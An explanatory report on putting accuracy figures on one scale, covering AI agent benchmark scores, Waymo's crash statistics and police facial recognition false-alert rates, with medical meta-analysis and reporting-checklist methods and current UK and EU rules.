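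Task choice can also reverse a ranking. Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 points at Epoch's work, but Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first across 206 tasks in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They chose fields where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and left out others, such as government and real estate. They also found GPT-6.2 Astra bad at software engineering.

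Lee found the same split between two earlier models in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose describing such uneven abilities with a profile for each model.

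### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reported that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported the 25% as a 75% failure rate.

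The average success rate depends on how much of each kind of work researchers hand over. Suppose a team delegated only monitoring and serving code. If monitoring made up a fifth of the tasks, the overall success rate would be 36%, and if it made up three-fifths, the rate would be 57%, even though the agents were equally good in both cases. That 21-point difference is nearly as large as the rise OpenAI reported between March and October.

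The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that OpenAI's task mix changed, so better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the rise. Better models must explain some of it too, because the top score on the Remote Labor Index, which doesn't depend on what researchers choose to delegate, rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. However, testers also gave newer models better tools.

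Tasks that would take a person the same time aren't necessarily equally hard for AI agents. At OpenAI, success fell to 35% on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. On the Remote Labor Index, success didn't fall as human working time rose. Agents couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly, but they took only minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

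OpenAI's grading method adds another uncertainty. *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier OpenAI report from September with the same main title, explains that an AI classifier judged whether tasks had succeeded and that tasks with uncertain outcomes were left out. If the November figure comes from the same method, it has the same weakness as a precision figure that leaves out unconfirmed police alerts. Suppose the classifier could settle only 60 of 100 tasks and 46% of those succeeded. The true number of successes could then be anywhere from 28 to 68 of the 100.

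The September report also counted a task as successful if a researcher had stepped in to help. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one intervention, so counting only unaided successes would cut their number by more than half.

Anthropic's comparable figure looks lower. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. But Anthropic measured the share of all this work, weighted by human working time, while OpenAI measured the share of tasks that researchers chose to delegate. If OpenAI's researchers delegated half of their work and agents finished 46% of that, agents would have done 23% of all their work. Anthropic also counts Claude as leading a task if it completes most of it under human supervision, and Claude supplies some of the ratings.

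### One model with two setups

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can explore an unfamiliar environment and work out how to solve it. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, verified a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but the same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup. The scores differ almost entirely because the operating conditions were different.

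MindStudio, a software vendor, described a similar adapter that preserved GPT-6 Astra's reasoning between steps when the model scored 99.9%. MindStudio considered the adapter fair if the products people use also preserve reasoning, but objected that OpenAI's launch chart compared the result with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions.

That objection applies to the newer models too. Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, about nine points above GPT-6.2 Astra. It appears to lose by 21 points when compared with GPT-6.2 Astra's adapted score, but a similar adapter might have raised Fable 5.2's score as well.

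Journalists can misreport the operating conditions even when a test has only one setup. VentureBeat's headline *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* (2026) refers to everyday use in companies, but the failure rate in the article comes from structured benchmarks.

### One success rate, two kinds of agent

An average can also conceal whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. Consider two imaginary agents that each succeed 46% of the time and try every task five times:

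| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Always succeeds on 46% of tasks and always fails on the rest | Has a 46% chance on every attempt at every task |
| Average success rate | 46% | 46% |
| Tasks completed on all five attempts | 46% | 2% |
| Tasks completed at least once | 46% | 95% |

A user of agent A can learn which tasks to give it. Agent B might fail today at something it did well yesterday, so someone has to check all its work. A vendor who let agent B try five times and kept the best result could report a 95% success rate, while a customer who needed all five tries to succeed would report 2%.

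*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures of such differences. PREreview, a site for reviews of research papers, groups them into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Consistency includes whether repeated runs have the same outcome, and robustness includes whether the outcome changes when the request is reworded or a tool has a fault. Predictability covers how well an agent's confidence matches its results. One measure of this, the Brier score, squares the gap between confidence and outcome. An agent that is 90% confident scores 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails, so lower is better.

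Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which covers 15 agents on two benchmarks, shows that recent gains in capability have brought only small improvements in reliability. This could explain why a manager who sees benchmark scores climbing and an employee who checks the output every day disagree about how much agents have improved.

### Waymo's crashes and the freeway ban

In September 2026, the driverless taxi company Waymo announced that its cars had been in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the difference as 841 crashes over 271 million miles. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", as Kelety (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles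 from state freeways*.

If the 841 avoided injury crashes are 82% of the expected total, human drivers would have had about 1,026 over the same distance, and Waymo's cars had about 185. Waymo's rate is then one per 1.5 million miles, compared with one per 264,000 miles for human drivers. Accounting only for random variation in the 185 crashes, the reduction is between about 79% and 85%.

The human crash rate is less certain than Waymo's. Nobody records every mile that people drive, and police never hear about some minor crashes, so analysts have to estimate the total miles and the unreported crashes. If the human rate were half what Waymo assumed, the reduction would be 64%. The human rate would have to be less than a fifth of the assumed rate to erase Waymo's advantage, which is hard to believe. But the average for all human drivers includes people who are drunk or tired, so a sober, alert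 driver would be a tougher comparison.

Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. An empty car has no occupants to injure, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one, so Waymo's injury rate per mile would be lower even if its cars drove no better. If half of the 271 million miles had been empty, dividing by passenger miles would double Waymo's rate and cut the reduction to about 64%.

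The average also depends on which roads the cars used. According to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), Waymo had allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas, so most of the miles were probably on city streets. Suppose 5% of the miles were on freeways and Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers there. If people crash equally often per mile on both kinds of road, an 86% reduction on the other roads would still give an 82% reduction overall.

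The events behind the ban could not have changed the 82%, because a mistake that injures nobody is not included in a count of injury crashes, however dangerous it was. *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* (Kenney, 2026) links the ban to incidents in which several cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) places the construction-zone encounters on Highway 101. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries.

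The regulator's concern is closer to sensitivity, the share of closures in the cars' path that they recognise. The two-by-two table works well here because a road is either closed or open. Calculating the share would require a record of every closure the cars met. The 82% is good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than people on the roads where they have mostly driven, but it doesn't show how they behave around roadworks.

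Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo had paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept running on city streets. By 30 November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet.

### Where the diagnostic model fails

The two-by-two table requires a condition that is present or absent before the test begins. For example, a patient has tuberculosis or doesn't, whatever the blood test shows. One project on the Remote Labor Index, making an animated advertisement for a tree-care company, has no right answer fixed in advance. The advertisement is good enough if a client would accept it, and two clients may disagree.

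In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) finds that the model's weaknesses are harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors or made-up facts. They are also harder to count, because graders must first agree on what the fault is.

Most agent tests also have no equivalent of the passers-by who aren't on the watchlist. The agent receives only tasks it is supposed to complete, so there is no false positive rate and no way to apply Bayes' rule. Testers could recover part of the table by treating an agent's report that it has finished as the alert and acceptable work as the condition. If Fable 5.2 had reported all 240 projects as finished, 41% of those reports would have been correct. If it had reported failure on half of the 141 projects it failed, about 58% of its reports of finished work would have been correct, but its score on the index would be the same.

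Monitoring training runs is closer to diagnosis, since a run either has a fault or doesn't. The base rate of faults therefore matters again. If one run in ten is faulty and success means reaching the right verdict on each run, an agent that never reported a fault would succeed 90% of the time, which is higher than the 79% OpenAI reported.

The table also counts every mistake in the same cell equally. That is tolerable for police cameras, where a force mainly has to weigh missed suspects against mistaken stops. Agents make many more kinds of mistake, so Rabanser and colleagues include the severity of harm among their measures. An agent that fails at 10% of its tasks and costs $10 per failure loses $1 per task on average, while one that fails at 2% and costs $1,000 per failure loses $20.

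Waymo's results also depend on how severe a crash must be to count. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) gives a larger reduction than the 82% for all injury crashes. Both figures can be right, but serious crashes are rarer, so the 95% figure is less certain. Deaths are rarer still. At the American average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused only about three over the distance Waymo has driven.

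Medical researchers can spend years studying a blood test because it stays the same, but AI models can change within months. Fable 5 passed 15.8% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index in July 2026, and Fable 5.2 passed 41.3% in November. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65% on Epoch's tasks, but a month later their successors were 17 points apart. A score can also change when the model doesn't. GPT-6 Astra had 166 points on Epoch's index when Lee compared it with Fable 5.1, and 169 in Mantell and Stewart's October summary.

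A driverless car's software changes as well, so Waymo's 82% reduction probably averages over many versions. If the newest version had driven ten million miles at the fleet's average crash rate, it would have had about seven injury crashes, and the 95% interval for its reduction relative to human drivers would run from about 62% to 93%. That would show that it was safer than human drivers, but not whether it was better or worse than the previous version.

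## How can figures from different deployments be put on one scale?

Camera figures from two police forces are easier to reconcile than two scores for an AI agent, because every force counts roughly the same things: faces, alerts and mistaken alerts. An analyst can put them on one scale in five steps:

1. Restore the raw counts behind each percentage.
2. Divide the false alerts by faces and, separately, by alerts.
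3. Attach an interval to each rate, to allow for chance.
4. Adjust for the length of the watchlist and for the threshold.
5. Only then ask whether the crowd, the photographs or the conditions explain what is left.

Each step rests on more assumptions than the one before. Someone who starts by asking whether Sussex has easier crowds than London may end up explaining a difference that is due to chance.

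### Finding the counts

There are three conflicting totals for the number of faces scanned in Essex's early deployments. Essex Police reports four false alerts among "more than 108,000 faces" in 76 deployments. Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* gives 383,356 faces for 38 deployments up to February 2025, so the force's total must be too low. Statewatch repeats a figure from The Guardian of 2.2 million for 2024 and 2025. That looks too high, because the remaining deployments would have to average about 47,000 faces each, and the busiest of the 16 that the force itemises had 32,976. Four false alerts come to 37 per million faces with the lowest total and 1.8 per million with the highest, and no later step can correct this twentyfold uncertainty.

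Sometimes a second source shows that a count is wrong. Statewatch reports 44 arrests from 1.7 million scans in London in the first four months of 2026, but the Metropolitan Police log lists 50 arrests by 16 January.

A count of faces can also exceed the number of people. Surrey Police lists 67,642 faces for one Saturday before Christmas in Guildford, or about 12,300 an hour. The National Physical Laboratory estimated 4,800 passers-by an hour on its busiest day on Oxford Street in London. Guildford's high street is not busier than Oxford Street, so the software probably counted many people several times. If so, the rate per face is lower than the rate per person.

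Forces may also differ in which false alerts they count. In Western Australia, officers spoke to someone after each of the nine incorrect alerts, according to the police commissioner's remarks in Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026). Either the officers reviewing alerts never rejected one, or the force left rejected alerts out of its count. EconoTimes' *Western Australia Facial Recognition Trial Reports 122 Arrests, Alert Links Unspecified* (2026) notes that the link between the trial's alerts and arrests is also unclear.

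A missing count can sometimes be estimated from other figures. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* gives 173 arrests, 470,000 faces and one false alert for the 24 operations with fixed cameras in Croydon, but not the number of alerts. The Metropolitan Police log lists 12 operations at the same spot between January and March 2026, with 161 alerts, 89 arrests and one false alert. If alerts led to arrests at the same rate in the other operations, the pilot had about 310 alerts, of which 0.3% were wrong. There must have been at least 174 alerts (the arrests plus the false alert), so at most 0.6% were wrong.

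### Exact intervals and the rule of three

The usual formula for a 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, works badly when there are only a few errors. For one false alert in 470,000 faces, it gives a lower end below zero. Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published an exact method in 1934 that avoids this. The lower end of their interval is the rate at which a count at least as high as the one observed would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which a count at least as low would happen only 2.5% of the time.

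Western Australia had nine false alerts in 1,380,882 faces, an estimated rate of 6.5 per million. The 95% confidence interval is 3.0 to 12.4 per million, which corresponds to 4.1 to 17.1 expected alerts. If 4.1 were expected, there would be a 2.5% chance of nine or more, and if 17.1 were expected, there would be a 2.5% chance of nine or fewer.

With no errors at all there is only an upper end to find. If each of *n* independent trials has a probability *p* of an error, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest rate that the result leaves reasonably possible:

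(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on an error rate at about 3/n when n trials produce no errors, so an error-free run of 100 trials is compatible with an error rate of 3%. The Home Office's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* gives an incorrect alert rate of 0 for the port of Holyhead, where three of the listed deployments scanned 3,571 faces in total. For those three, the rule gives an upper limit of about one false alert in 1,200 faces, which only just meets the College of Policing's ceiling of one in 1,000.

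### "100 percent" in Sussex and no false alerts in Essex

In January 2026, Sussex Police described its facial recognition system as "100 percent" accurate. According to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*, the force had scanned 180,000 faces and received 61 alerts, all correct.

By the rule of three, the Sussex result is consistent with up to about 5% of alerts being wrong in the long run, and with up to one false alert per 60,000 faces. At the rate in the 2026 London log, Sussex's 180,000 faces would produce 0.66 false alerts on average, so a system as good as London's would have had a 52% chance of being "100 percent" accurate there. The result does rule out a system ten times worse than London's, which would have produced six or seven false alerts on average.

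Essex had also received 61 alerts by February 2025, and one was wrong. That means 98.4% of its alerts were correct, and the exact interval for the share that were wrong is 0.04% to 8.8%. Biometric Update reported an accuracy of 99.9997% because it divided by the number of faces rather than by alerts. The records of Sussex and Essex differ by one wrong alert, which could have happened to either force.

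The more recent Essex claim rests on more data. Biometric Update, citing an announcement by the supplier Corsight, reports that the force had no false alerts among 173 alerts from 353,000 faces after it resumed deployments in April 2026. The upper limits on the false alert rate are 8.5 per million faces and 1.7% of alerts.

A company has an interest in reporting zero false alerts, but the force's own page mostly supports the figure. The 16 deployments listed there produced 145 alerts from 281,344 faces, none of them marked incorrect. However, the page also records one "incorrect intervention", on a day when the force marked all 15 alerts as correct. Perhaps officers approached the wrong person in the crowd after a correct match, or someone entered a false alert in the wrong column. If it was a false alert, the upper limit on the false alert rate for the 353,000 faces rises from 8.5 to about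 13 per million.

At the laboratory's rate for Corsight's software, checking 353,000 faces against a list of about 2,250 names should have produced roughly eight false alerts, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 2,000. There were none, so the software seems to do better on the street than the laboratory estimated. Repeated counting could also explain the result. If the cameras counted each person three times, one would expect only two or three false alerts, and none would not be surprising.

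### Seven deployments in one table

The table covers the first three steps for seven sets of deployments. Where there were no false alerts, the figure in brackets is the rule-of-three limit or its exact equivalent. The other brackets give exact 95% intervals.

| Deployment | Faces | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per million faces | Share of alerts that were false | Threshold | Watchlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
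| Western Australia, June–October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 6.5 (3.0–12.4) | 3.1% (1.4–5.8%) | unpublished | 4,000 or 8,000 in press reports |
| Metropolitan Police, 6 January–16 October 2026 | 4,646,590 | 2,878 | 17 | 3.7 (2.1–5.9) | 0.6% (0.3–0.9%) | 0.64 | 14,874–18,800 |
| Croydon pilot, October 2025–March 2026 | 470,000 | unpublished, about 310 | 1 | 2.1 (0.05–11.9) | at most 0.6% | 0.64 in 2026 | 14,874–17,909 in 2026 |
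| British Transport Police, February–September 2026 | 500,000 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 (0.05–11.1) | 100% (2.5–100%) | 0.64 | several hundred to a few thousand |
| Essex, from April 2026 | 353,000 | 173 | 0 | 0 (up to 8.5) | 0% (up to 1.7%) | 55, Corsight scale | about 1,900–2,600 |
| Surrey, November 2025–November 2026 | 365,465 | 48 | 0 | 0 (up to 8.2) | 0% (up to 6.1%) | unpublished | 6,535–12,708 |
| Sussex, to January 2026 | 180,000 | 61 | 0 | 0 (up to 16.7) | 0% (up to 4.8%) | not given | not given |

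The Croydon row overlaps with the London one because half the pilot took place in 2026. Surrey's face total excludes three deployments for which no count was available. Its log also includes seven alerts from Woking that are in none of the four categories, although officers treated at least six of those people as if the match were correct.

The intervals for the rate per face all overlap. The share of alerts that were false ranges from 0% to 100%, but the 100% comes from a single alert, and its interval starts at 2.5%. Ranking these forces by their published percentages would mostly reflect luck and the number of wanted people in the crowd.

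### Do Western Australia and London differ by more than chance?

Western Australia's false alert rate per face scanned was 1.8 times London's. It scanned 23% of the faces and had nine of the two forces' 26 false alerts. If the true rates were equal, it would have had about six on average, and nine or more about 12% of the time. The ratio of the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 4.2, so these counts don't show that the true rates differ.

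Wrong alerts made up 3.1% of all alerts in Western Australia and 0.6% in London, and a gap that large would arise by chance about once in 3,000 tries. Most of the gap comes from the difference in correct alerts. London had about 616 per million faces and Western Australia about 205, probably because London's list was two to four times as long.

Adjusting for watchlist size changes the conclusion about the rate per face. A longer list should produce proportionately more false alerts, yet London, with about 17,800 names, had fewer per face. Scaled to a list of 10,000 names, London's rate is about 2 false alerts per million faces, while Western Australia's is 8 if its list held 8,000 people and 16 if it held 4,000. Even if it held 8,000, chance would produce a gap like that only about 0.2% of the time.

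*Western Australia Police claim LFR trial success after 900K scans* (McConvey, 2026) confirms that NEC provides the Western Australian system, so both forces use the same company's software. The simplest explanation for the gap is a lower threshold in Western Australia. False alerts from NEC's software should fall about sevenfold between thresholds of 0.60 and 0.64, so a fourfold gap would fit a Western Australian threshold of about 0.61, though the force hasn't published its setting. Older photographs or a different version of the algorithm from London's could have the same effect.

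Essex is harder to place because Corsight's scores have their own scale. The laboratory's footage allows a rough conversion, since both companies' software ran on it with watchlists of about 180,000 images. Corsight's software had a false alert rate of 0.17% at a setting of 55, while NEC's had 0.25% at 0.60 and 0.05% at 0.62. A setting of 55 in Essex is therefore roughly equivalent to one just above 0.60 in London, which is looser than the 0.64 London uses. Each of these rates comes from ten false alerts or fewer, so the conversion could easily be off by 0.01 or 0.02.

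Differences between crowds come last because they are large even within one force. At the Perth Royal Show, Western Australian police scanned 223,749 faces and received 15 alerts, or 67 per million. The rest of the trial produced 239 per million. A show full of families presumably has fewer wanted people than a bus station, so the rates could differ even if the software performed the same. The force hasn't published how many of the nine false alerts came from the show, so we can't tell whether that crowd was also easier or harder for the software.

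### Why ten walks by one volunteer are not ten cases

All these intervals assume that each trial is independent of the others. Tests with volunteers break that assumption because someone whom the software misses once is likely to be missed again. Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

effective number = number of walks ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of walks per person, and *ρ* measures how alike one person's walks are, from 0 (no more alike than two strangers' walks) to 1 (always the same result). In the laboratory test, 401 volunteers made 3,988 walks, or about ten each. If *ρ* was 0.25, those walks gave about as much information as 1,230 independent ones, and the interval around the 89.3% sensitivity would run from 87.6% to 91.0% instead of 88.3% to 90.3%. If *ρ* was 1, they gave only as much information as 401 independent walks.

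False alerts cluster even more, since three volunteers set off all seven at a threshold of 55. At 63 there were none, but the upper limit of 0.075% on the false alert rate holds only if the walks are independent. If each volunteer counts once, the limit is 3 ÷ 401, or 0.75%. The right limit is somewhere between the two, probably nearer 0.75%.

Street deployments have a milder form of the same problem. A commuter who passes the Croydon cameras every week is one face tested many times. If she resembles nobody on the list, her twentieth pass adds almost no information beyond the first.

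### How medicine pools accuracy studies

Medical reviewers often need to combine many small studies of one test into a single estimate. They can't just add up the tables, because studies use different thresholds, and a lower threshold catches more disease but also raises more false alarms. The standard solution is the bivariate random-effects model. It is "bivariate" because it handles sensitivity and specificity as a pair, and "random-effects" because it assumes that each study has its own true values, scattered around an average.

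The model has two layers. In the lower one, chance decides how many of a study's ill patients test positive and how many of its healthy patients test negative, given that study's true rates. In the upper one, the true rates vary between studies. Analysts first convert each rate to a logit, which stretches the scale so that it has no limits at 0% and 100%:

logit(*p*) = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

They then estimate five numbers: the average logit for sensitivity, the average for specificity, how much each varies between studies, and the correlation between them. *Meta-Analytic Modeling to Define Decision Thresholds for Cerebrospinal Fluid Heparin-Binding Protein*, a review of a spinal fluid test for infections caught in hospital, uses this method. Its reviewers built a two-by-two table for each study, fitted the model, and calculated the diagnostic odds ratio from the pooled rates.

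The averages give one summary point. When studies used different thresholds, a summary curve is more useful because it shows the sensitivity to expect at each specificity, much as an ROC curve does for a single test.

A doctor at a new hospital needs something else again. The confidence interval around the pooled average shows how well reviewers know the average, and it shrinks as studies accumulate. The prediction interval shows where the next site's true rate is likely to fall, and it stays wide if sites really differ:

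prediction interval = average ± *t* × √(variance between sites + squared standard error of the average)

The multiplier *t* is larger when there are few sites. The laboratory's five days of filming are a small example, with each day treated as a site. Sensitivity ranged from 84.2% to 93.3% across the days. Averaging on the logit scale gives about 89.5%, with a confidence interval of roughly 84% to 93%. The prediction interval for a sixth day runs from about 71% to 97%. The Cambridge team's 51% in Chelmsford is far below that interval, so Chelmsford differed from the laboratory's days by much more than those days differed from one another.

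### Judging the studies before pooling them

Pooling biased studies gives a precise but biased answer, so reviewers rate the studies first. Most use QUADAS (Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies). Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues published the current version, *QUADAS-3*, in February 2026. Reviewers describe an ideal trial for their question, then rate each estimate for risk of bias in four areas: the participants, the test under study, the target condition (including how the study established it) and the analysis. For the first three, they also judge whether the study applies to their question. Rating each estimate, rather than the whole study as in the previous version, suits a study like the laboratory's, whose sensitivity estimate is much more reliable than its false alert rate.

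Reviewers using *QUADAS-3* have already found problems that would be familiar in policing. *Diagnostic Accuracy of VE1 Immunohistochemistry for BRAF p.V600E in Colorectal Carcinoma*, a review of a tissue stain that detects a mutation in bowel cancer, rated 20 of 28 estimates at high risk of bias because of how the studies chose their participants. It also found studies that chose thresholds after seeing the results, and studies that checked only some samples against the genetic test.

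A police log would do badly by these standards. Its figure for false alerts would get a fair rating if officers check nearly every alert, but any claim about sensitivity would be at high risk of bias.

Researchers announced plans for an AI version, QUADAS-AI, in 2021. QUADAS-C, an extension for comparing tests, came out the same year. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* explains that QUADAS-C covers comparisons of one model with another, or of a model with a clinician, and that current guidance recommends using it alongside QUADAS-3. QUADAS-C isn't meant for indirect comparisons, where each test is evaluated in a separate study, and every comparison between two police forces is indirect. The laboratory's runs of NEC's and Corsight's software on the same footage are among the few comparisons that would qualify.

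### Why the model cannot run on police records

The bivariate model needs all four cells of the two-by-two table from each site, but police logs don't include the misses. An analyst could fill the gap by assuming a sensitivity of 89% at every site, but the model's sensitivity estimate would then only repeat that assumption.

The false alert rate can be pooled by itself. Excluding Croydon, which would otherwise be counted twice, the table's six rows total 27 false alerts in about 7.4 million faces, or 3.6 per million. Differences as large as those between the forces would arise by chance 10% to 25% of the time, depending on the statistical test, so a single rate per face is a tolerable summary. However, London supplies 63% of the faces, so the pooled rate mostly reflects London's.

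Critics of pooling object that the average may not describe any real site. For example, averaging the two Essex test results, 89.3% and 50.7%, on the logit scale gives a sensitivity of about 75%, which neither team observed and which would mislead a commander who planned around it, whichever test was right.

The objection is strongest for precision. Across the same six rows, 0.8% of alerts were false. British Transport Police could have learned almost nothing from that figure about its stations, where the only alert was false. Even within London, alerts averaged 619 per million faces but ranged from zero in Shoreditch on 21 August to about 3,500 in Wood Green on 16 September.

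It is weaker for the false alert rate per face, which depends much less on who is in the crowd. For a force that is about to buy its first van and has no data of its own, 3.6 false alerts per million faces is a better starting guess than Sussex's zero. But there have been too few false alerts outside London and Western Australia to calculate a trustworthy prediction interval for that force yet.

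## What must a report contain for deployments to be compared?

An analyst who compares Western Australia with London has to guess the Australian threshold, although police set it before every deployment. Many of the gaps in the published records are numbers that the force had at the time but didn't publish. Medical researchers had the same trouble with one another's papers and drew up a checklist in response.

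### Checklists for medical tests

In 2003 a group of researchers and journal editors published STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy), a list of what every paper on the accuracy of a medical test should include. The current version, *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), has 30 items. A test's accuracy changes with the people tested, so a reader needs to know who took the test, where, and after which earlier tests.

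Several items bear directly on the police disputes. Researchers have to state whether they chose the threshold before seeing the results, whether the people who decided the right answer already knew the test result, and how they handled unclear results and missing data. They also have to include the two-by-two table, confidence intervals, and a diagram showing how many participants dropped out at each stage. Fussey and Murray's account of the London trials in effect contains such a diagram. Printing it beside the headline would have made it harder to mistake unconfirmed alerts for innocent people.

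*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) describes a 40-item version of STARD for AI, developed with more than 240 researchers, patients and other interested people. According to *AUDIT-AI*, a research protocol mapped to the list, four of the items are revised from STARD and 14 are new. Authors now have to report the software version, the devices that captured the data, any tests for bias, and how closely the test data match the patients doctors will use the system on. They also have to state whether anyone can audit the system's stored outputs. A police camera system would do badly on that last item because it is designed to delete everything about people who set off no alert, so staff have to record the number of faces on the day.

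Checklists have improved reporting, but not by much. Bossuyt and colleagues cite evaluations that found an average gain of 1.4 reported items after the 2003 STARD checklist, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 2.2. *Quality of reporting in cardiac MRI, CT and SPECT diagnostic accuracy studies* found that the share of items reported rose from 65% to 74% for MRI and from 62% to 79% for CT, but stayed at about 72% for SPECT, a type of nuclear scan. Reporting quality was more closely associated with a journal's impact factor than with whether its instructions to authors mentioned STARD.

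Making a checklist mandatory may not help much more. In *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory*, the median paper reported 18 of 29 items in 2015 and 19.5 in 2019. All of these are before-and-after comparisons, so some of the gain might have happened anyway. Researchers can also ignore the checklist. In *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines*, only five of 74 ultrasound studies cited STARD in their methods, and the average study reported about two-thirds of the items. Researchers who do fill in a checklist may still leave gaps. In one filled-in copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, nine entries are blank, including sample size, bias and the availability of data.

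### Standards for biometric tests

The international standard for testing biometric systems, ISO/IEC 19795, distinguishes technology, scenario and operational tests. In a technology test, engineers run algorithms on stored images, so they can repeat the test exactly. In a scenario test, volunteers use a complete system in a setting that imitates real use. An operational test measures a system in its real setting, with its real users.

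By these definitions, the National Physical Laboratory's replay of its 2022 footage was mainly a technology test, although the footage came from real streets. The Cambridge test in Chelmsford, with hired actors and live vans, was closer to a scenario test. Police logs are operational. Labelling the 89% and the 51% this way would have warned readers not to treat them as measurements of the same thing, though it wouldn't have explained the gap. A part of the standard published in 2024 covers how testers should measure and report differences between demographic groups. The standard is voluntary and doesn't require police forces to publish anything.

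The College of Policing issued guidance for British police forces in 2022. It sets a ceiling of 0.1% on the false alert rate and defines the true recognition rate, which is sensitivity measured by seeding, and recognition time, which is the average delay between a wanted person passing the camera and the alert. Forces should record the false alert and true recognition rates and report them to the senior officer responsible for the system. The guidance on these metrics doesn't call for publishing them.

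The College's advice is misleading on one point. The College tells forces that the number of people scanned greatly affects the number of false alerts, and that watchlist size affects it less. At low error rates, false alerts grow in proportion to both, so a commander who follows this advice might double the watchlist without expecting twice as many false alerts.

### What the law asks for

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding abduction victims or suspects in listed serious crimes. A force that relies on an exception must notify the national market surveillance and data protection authorities of each use. These authorities report every year to the European Commission, which publishes a summary.

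The act requires those reports to give the number of requests for authorisation and the decisions of judges or independent authorities. The reports exclude sensitive operational data and don't have to count alerts, mistakes or faces, so a reader could learn how often courts approved the technology without learning how often it was wrong. The act's separate rules for high-risk systems make suppliers declare accuracy figures, but in the instructions for use, which are written for the buyer.

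The UK is still designing its law. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, the government said it intended to create specific powers and duties and an independent oversight body. The accompanying announcement, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (Home Office, 2026), adds a legal code of practice and independent testing for bias, and says the new body could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports a further commitment to evaluate systems properly and keep them under review. Immigration officers already have rules on accuracy thresholds and watchlists (McConvey, *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement*, 2026).

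Testing for bias won't settle much unless the testers publish the threshold they used and the kind of mistake they counted. The test of Cognitec's software showed that the result can depend on both. The same applies to the Home Office's announcement, which describes a new algorithm for searching still images as "highly accurate and without bias".

William Webster, who oversees police use of biometrics, has seen forces run deployments differently. In the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomed the plans but asked how national technical and operational standards would emerge. When he wrote on 17 November, the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new law, had not reached Parliament. Eight days later, MPs opened an inquiry into whether police technology delivers its intended benefits (Home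 Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026)). Either the code or the inquiry could reasonably call for a common record of deployments.

### Four published records

The Metropolitan Police and Essex Police publish results for individual deployments. The Home Office does the same for Holyhead port in *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*. The Western Australia Police Force's main page gives totals for the trial and for one event, and links to a deployment register and statistics by district.

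| Field | London log | Holyhead table | Essex page | Western Australia page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software version | no | no | only in the title of a linked test | no |
| Threshold | every row | every row | 55 for all deployments | "conservative" |
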